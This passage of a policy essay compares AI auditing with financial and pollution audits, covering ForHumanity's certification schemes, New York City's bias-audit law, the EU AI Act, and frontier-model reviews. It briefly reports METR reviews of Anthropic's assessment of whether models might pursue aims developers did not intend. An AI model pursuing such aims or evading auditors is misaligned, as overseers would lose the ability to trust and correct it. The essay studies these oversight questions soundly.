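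The recent improvement is also disputed. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, and the firm attributes the latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. He also notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. He suspects that the new board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but concedes that this is speculation because the process is secret.

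The figures Jha reported six weeks later do not fit well with the idea that the regulator was especially lenient towards the Big Four, since rates also fell steeply at small US firms. They do not rule out that it became more lenient towards US auditors in general, since the rate rose slightly at the foreign members of the global networks, which it also inspects.

Outsiders can have this dispute because US law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a public company auditor. Those reports let Kramer compare firms and years. Under IAAIS, ForHumanity reserves the right to inspect working papers, but its manual does not require it to publish what it finds.

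### The Gujarat experiment

Inspection results cannot isolate the effect of letting clients choose and pay their auditors, because clients choose and pay nearly all the inspected firms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this effect directly. Industrial plants there had to hire state-approved private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. As under IAAIS, each plant chose and paid its auditor.

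The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years, while the others carried on as before. For the 233 plants they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurement.
- They sent engineers to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements.
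- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the difference came from the terms of the work, not the kind of firm.

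Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its ordinary rules.

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than Enron, because randomisation removes most other explanations. It supports the first step of Carrier's argument, that companies behave better when an honest outsider checks them. But it undermines his confidence that an outside auditor with only a fee to gain will be honest, because Gujarat's auditors were officially approved outsiders and still did not report most of the violations.

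ForHumanity has adopted little of what the researchers changed. Its auditees choose their auditor and agree the fee with them. It has no bonus for accuracy, though liability for false certificates also gives auditors a reason to be accurate. Its inspections of working papers are the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements, but they are weaker because an auditor who invents a reading can also write papers that support it. ForHumanity could add repeat measurements of its own, for example by having a second auditor recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the raw records. This would work for numbers and physical tests, but it would add less where a criterion requires only a written procedure, since the second auditor would be reading the same document.

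The experiment is a limited guide to auditing AI. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund and repeat measurements together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for bad readings, which probably explains why the worst polluters reduced their pollution most. An honest audit of an AI system may have less effect if nobody acts on the result.

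### ForHumanity's own interests

The independence rules apply to audit firms, but ForHumanity has a financial interest in the audits too. It writes the criteria, charges people to become certified auditors, and sells licences to certification bodies, consultants and makers of compliance software. Licensees owe it fees once they receive revenue from the work. It also inspects the licensees' audits and rules on appeals against its own criteria. In US accounting, separate bodies write the accounting rules, license accountants and inspect the firms.

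The conflict of interest is milder than in Carrier's 2019 plan, under which only companies that passed would pay to use the seal. A certification body now owes ForHumanity money whether its client passes or fails, but ForHumanity still gains when companies buy more audits. As long as audits are voluntary, strict criteria may drive customers away, and suspending a busy licensee would cost ForHumanity income. ForHumanity also requires several certificates at once for many systems, and it gains from this even where the requirement is sensible.

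ForHumanity has three safeguards. The first is that it is a non-profit with no shareholders, although it still needs income. The second is that all licensees accept the same non-negotiable terms. This stops a large audit firm from bargaining for special treatment, but it does not address an interest that ForHumanity shares with all of them. The third safeguard, deference to regulators, is the strongest in principle. Where a government has approved a scheme, only that government can change the criteria. Elsewhere ForHumanity decides for itself, so this safeguard is missing where it depends most on voluntary customers. Carrier said in the Pondering AI interview that in many places governments will not approve any set of rules.

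### Taking the choice away from the auditee

Other proposals from 2026 differ on how far independence should go. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies that build the most advanced AI. The signatories want evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. These conditions are close to ForHumanity's and also let the company pick its evaluator. But the signatories also ask companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing one lenient firm.

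*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would act as a neutral intermediary, accrediting AI auditors, funding them from industry fees and assigning them to audits. The company under audit would neither select the auditor nor pay it directly, which are two of the changes from Gujarat that ForHumanity lacks.

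Companies would choose whether to pay the fees, which is the clearinghouse's weak point. Gujarat's plants could not avoid an audit, but an AI company that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse unless the law or its customers required it to join. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government that ran it. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn of growing partisan influence on federal agencies, and if Kramer's suspicions about the PCAOB are right, such influence has already weakened the overseer that ForHumanity and others use as their model.

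ForHumanity could introduce neutral assignment of auditors without waiting for Congress. It already keeps a register of licensed firms and binds them all to the same contract, so it could require auditees to accept a qualified firm drawn from that register. This would stop auditees from choosing their own auditor, but it would also let ForHumanity decide which of its paying licensees got the work, so the draw would have to be random or run by someone else.

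## What AI audits and certification have shown in practice

ForHumanity has written many rules. Its project list now includes more than 20 certification schemes, eleven of which cover privacy law in places including Brazil, Bermuda and Dubai's financial district. Volunteers began work on the EU AI Act in April 2021, on hiring tools in February 2023 and on large language models in January 2024. ForHumanity had about 300 contributors in 2021 and more than 3,200 by July 2026, according to its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*.

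These numbers show that people want to help write criteria, but not how many organisations have passed an audit against them. The project list gives no figures for certificates. In the Pondering AI interview, Carrier said that buyers of AI systems had begun to ask vendors about bias, data protection and explainability, and that some organisations were ready to seek outside assurance before any law required it because it helped them sell. He did not name a company that had been through a ForHumanity audit.

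ForHumanity has submitted a GDPR certification scheme in Europe, which matters more than the size of its membership because approval would give its criteria official standing. The GDPR allows data protection authorities to approve criteria for voluntary certification. In 2025, Carrier hoped that ForHumanity's scheme would be the first approved for AI, "assuming we can get it done". The project list includes schemes for the EU and UK versions of the GDPR but does not show whether any regulator has approved them. Approval would have limited legal effect, because a certified company remains fully responsible for obeying the GDPR, though a regulator must take the certificate into account when deciding on a fine.

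Where governments will not approve criteria, ForHumanity relies on buyers. In its 2026 guidance, it calls procurement a "critical gatekeeper" between profit-seeking technology and safe systems. A government department or a large bank could refuse to buy an uncertified tool, much as a lender asks a borrower for audited accounts. A small employer choosing among standard products has less power to insist on certification.

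### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants before using the tool. ForHumanity has its own scheme for this law and trains auditors to apply it.

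The required audit is narrow. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combined comparison can reveal poor results for Black women even when white women and Black men do well. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

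The law's definition of a tool is narrower still. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person. An employer that uses CV-ranking software to pick the top 50 candidates for interview automatically needs an audit, but one that tells recruiters to give the same software's ranking the same weight as work experience does not. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the definition, and they do not have to report the decision to the city.

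In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. Their 155 student investigators searched 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the two documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

That figure does not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might instead use no such software or have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above the common 0.8 threshold. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that it did not need an audit, so the published audits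 are poor evidence about hiring software in general.

The New York State Comptroller later audited DCWP, the department that enforces the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, yet three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

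The auditors had to say "potential" for the reason Wright and colleagues gave, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. But the department found one case and the auditors found 17 potential ones at the same companies, which is good evidence that the department's checks were weak.

Most of these failures happened before an auditor could do anything. Employers decided whether they needed an audit, and the city seldom questioned the decision. Carrier's argument depends on companies expecting an outside check, and few New York employers had reason to expect one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In the interview, Carrier complained that technology companies treat penalties of over $1 billion as a cost of doing business, so fines of this size are unlikely to deter a large employer that doesn't expect to be checked.

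For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that made the tools, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. ForHumanity's contracts and training would help with these problems, but not with employers that never hire an auditor.

Under US securities law, the SEC knows which companies have registered their securities, so it can see when one fails to file audited accounts. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software. A public register of these employers would let the city, journalists and rejected applicants see which audits were missing, and would probably improve compliance more than better audit criteria would.

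### Self-assessment and standards in the European Union

The EU AI Act closes part of New York's loophole. It classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, so a vendor of CV-ranking software cannot avoid the high-risk rules by telling recruiters to give the score less weight. The vendor must also register the system in an EU database. Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring tools to December 2027.

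However, the Act does not require an outside audit of such a tool. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the assessment must come from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated as competent and independent enough for the work.

| System | Who assesses conformity |
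|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where official standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Whoever the law on that product requires |

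ForHumanity's *EU AI Act*, its project page for the law, acknowledges that either self-assessment or a notified body may establish conformity. ForHumanity offers its scheme to notified bodies and other independent auditors. For hiring tools, an example ForHumanity has worked on for years, the customers for an independent audit will be companies that want more than the law requires. Such companies exist, but they are likely to be the more careful ones. The others may legally assess themselves, which Carrier's phrase "grading your own homework" fairly describes.

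ForHumanity also faces competition from official standards. In June 2026, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, approved EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. It sets out how a provider should organise its quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, which is also what ForHumanity's criteria are for.

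The official standard has a legal advantage. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC expected the reference for EN 18286 later in 2026. ForHumanity says its CORE scheme meets all obligations under regional AI laws, but a private organisation cannot create that presumption. A provider that can afford only one set of procedures has good reason to choose the official one. ForHumanity's best prospect may be to audit what the standards leave out, including how an employer uses a tool after buying it.

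Once the Commission publishes the reference, EN 18286 will have the kind of official backing that the SEC gives FASB's standards. The EU has copied this part of the financial model but does not require an outside auditor for most systems.

### Reviews of the most advanced models

An auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates, but there is no similar figure for whether a powerful general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe. Assessors of these models have mostly not tried to give a simple pass or fail.

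Brundage and colleagues, whose institute AVERI promotes frontier AI auditing, proposed four levels of assurance that separate an audit's finding from how confident readers can be in it. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Under this scheme, a company could do well in an audit that gave only modest assurance. ForHumanity's certificate combines the finding and the level of assurance, so a company that passed based on its documents receives the same certificate as one whose auditor chose to run demanding tests.

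METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gone furthest in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and METR has reviewed parts of these reports. Its first review of the section on automated research and development covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from such automation as very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

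Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August 2026 report's assessment of whether models might pursue aims that their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

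A pass-or-fail result would have left out most of this. A "pass" would have hidden the weak evidence, and a "fail" would have suggested that METR thought the models were dangerous. A financial auditor would have had an easier choice, because insufficient evidence rules out a clean opinion. By that standard, Anthropic's section would not have received one. ForHumanity could reach the same result with a criterion requiring sufficient evidence, but a single "no" would not show the judgement METR made.

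Breaking a question into yes-or-no parts does not always make it easier to answer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could not say firmly whether they had, even though the question seems ideal for a binary criterion and METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

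The terms of these reviews fall short of what an investor would expect from a financial audit. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, no listed company has the power to suppress its auditor's opinion. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

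By November METR had much more access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Financial auditors also keep their working papers confidential, but the PCAOB can inspect them, while METR's readers have no such inspector to rely on.

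### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Audits of frontier developers could soon become much more common. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
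- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

This is close to how a listed company supervises its accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the committee would also choose the auditor, but this is not among its stated duties.

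The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

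The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for their own standards, which the auditors will presumably apply. In 2025, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company should have independent audits, Carrier gave it "no chance in hell" of passing one. Under the accord OpenAI will have an auditor, but passing will be easier if OpenAI decides what the auditor must check.

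Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow scope, and still keep the same promise as a developer that paid for a thorough examination. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. The criticism is still sound, and New York's experience supports it, because employers there took advantage of a loose definition. ForHumanity's ban on consulting for audit clients would stop a firm from auditing controls it had helped design, but its auditees also negotiate the scope.

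Accountants are entering this market themselves. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The accountants have evidently concluded that an annual check, like ForHumanity's, is too infrequent for systems that change so often.

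A law signed in Illinois in July 2026 will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first such requirement in any US state. Because the law applies to a handful of very large companies, Illinois should avoid New York's difficulty in finding out who needs an audit. It will still need an equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.
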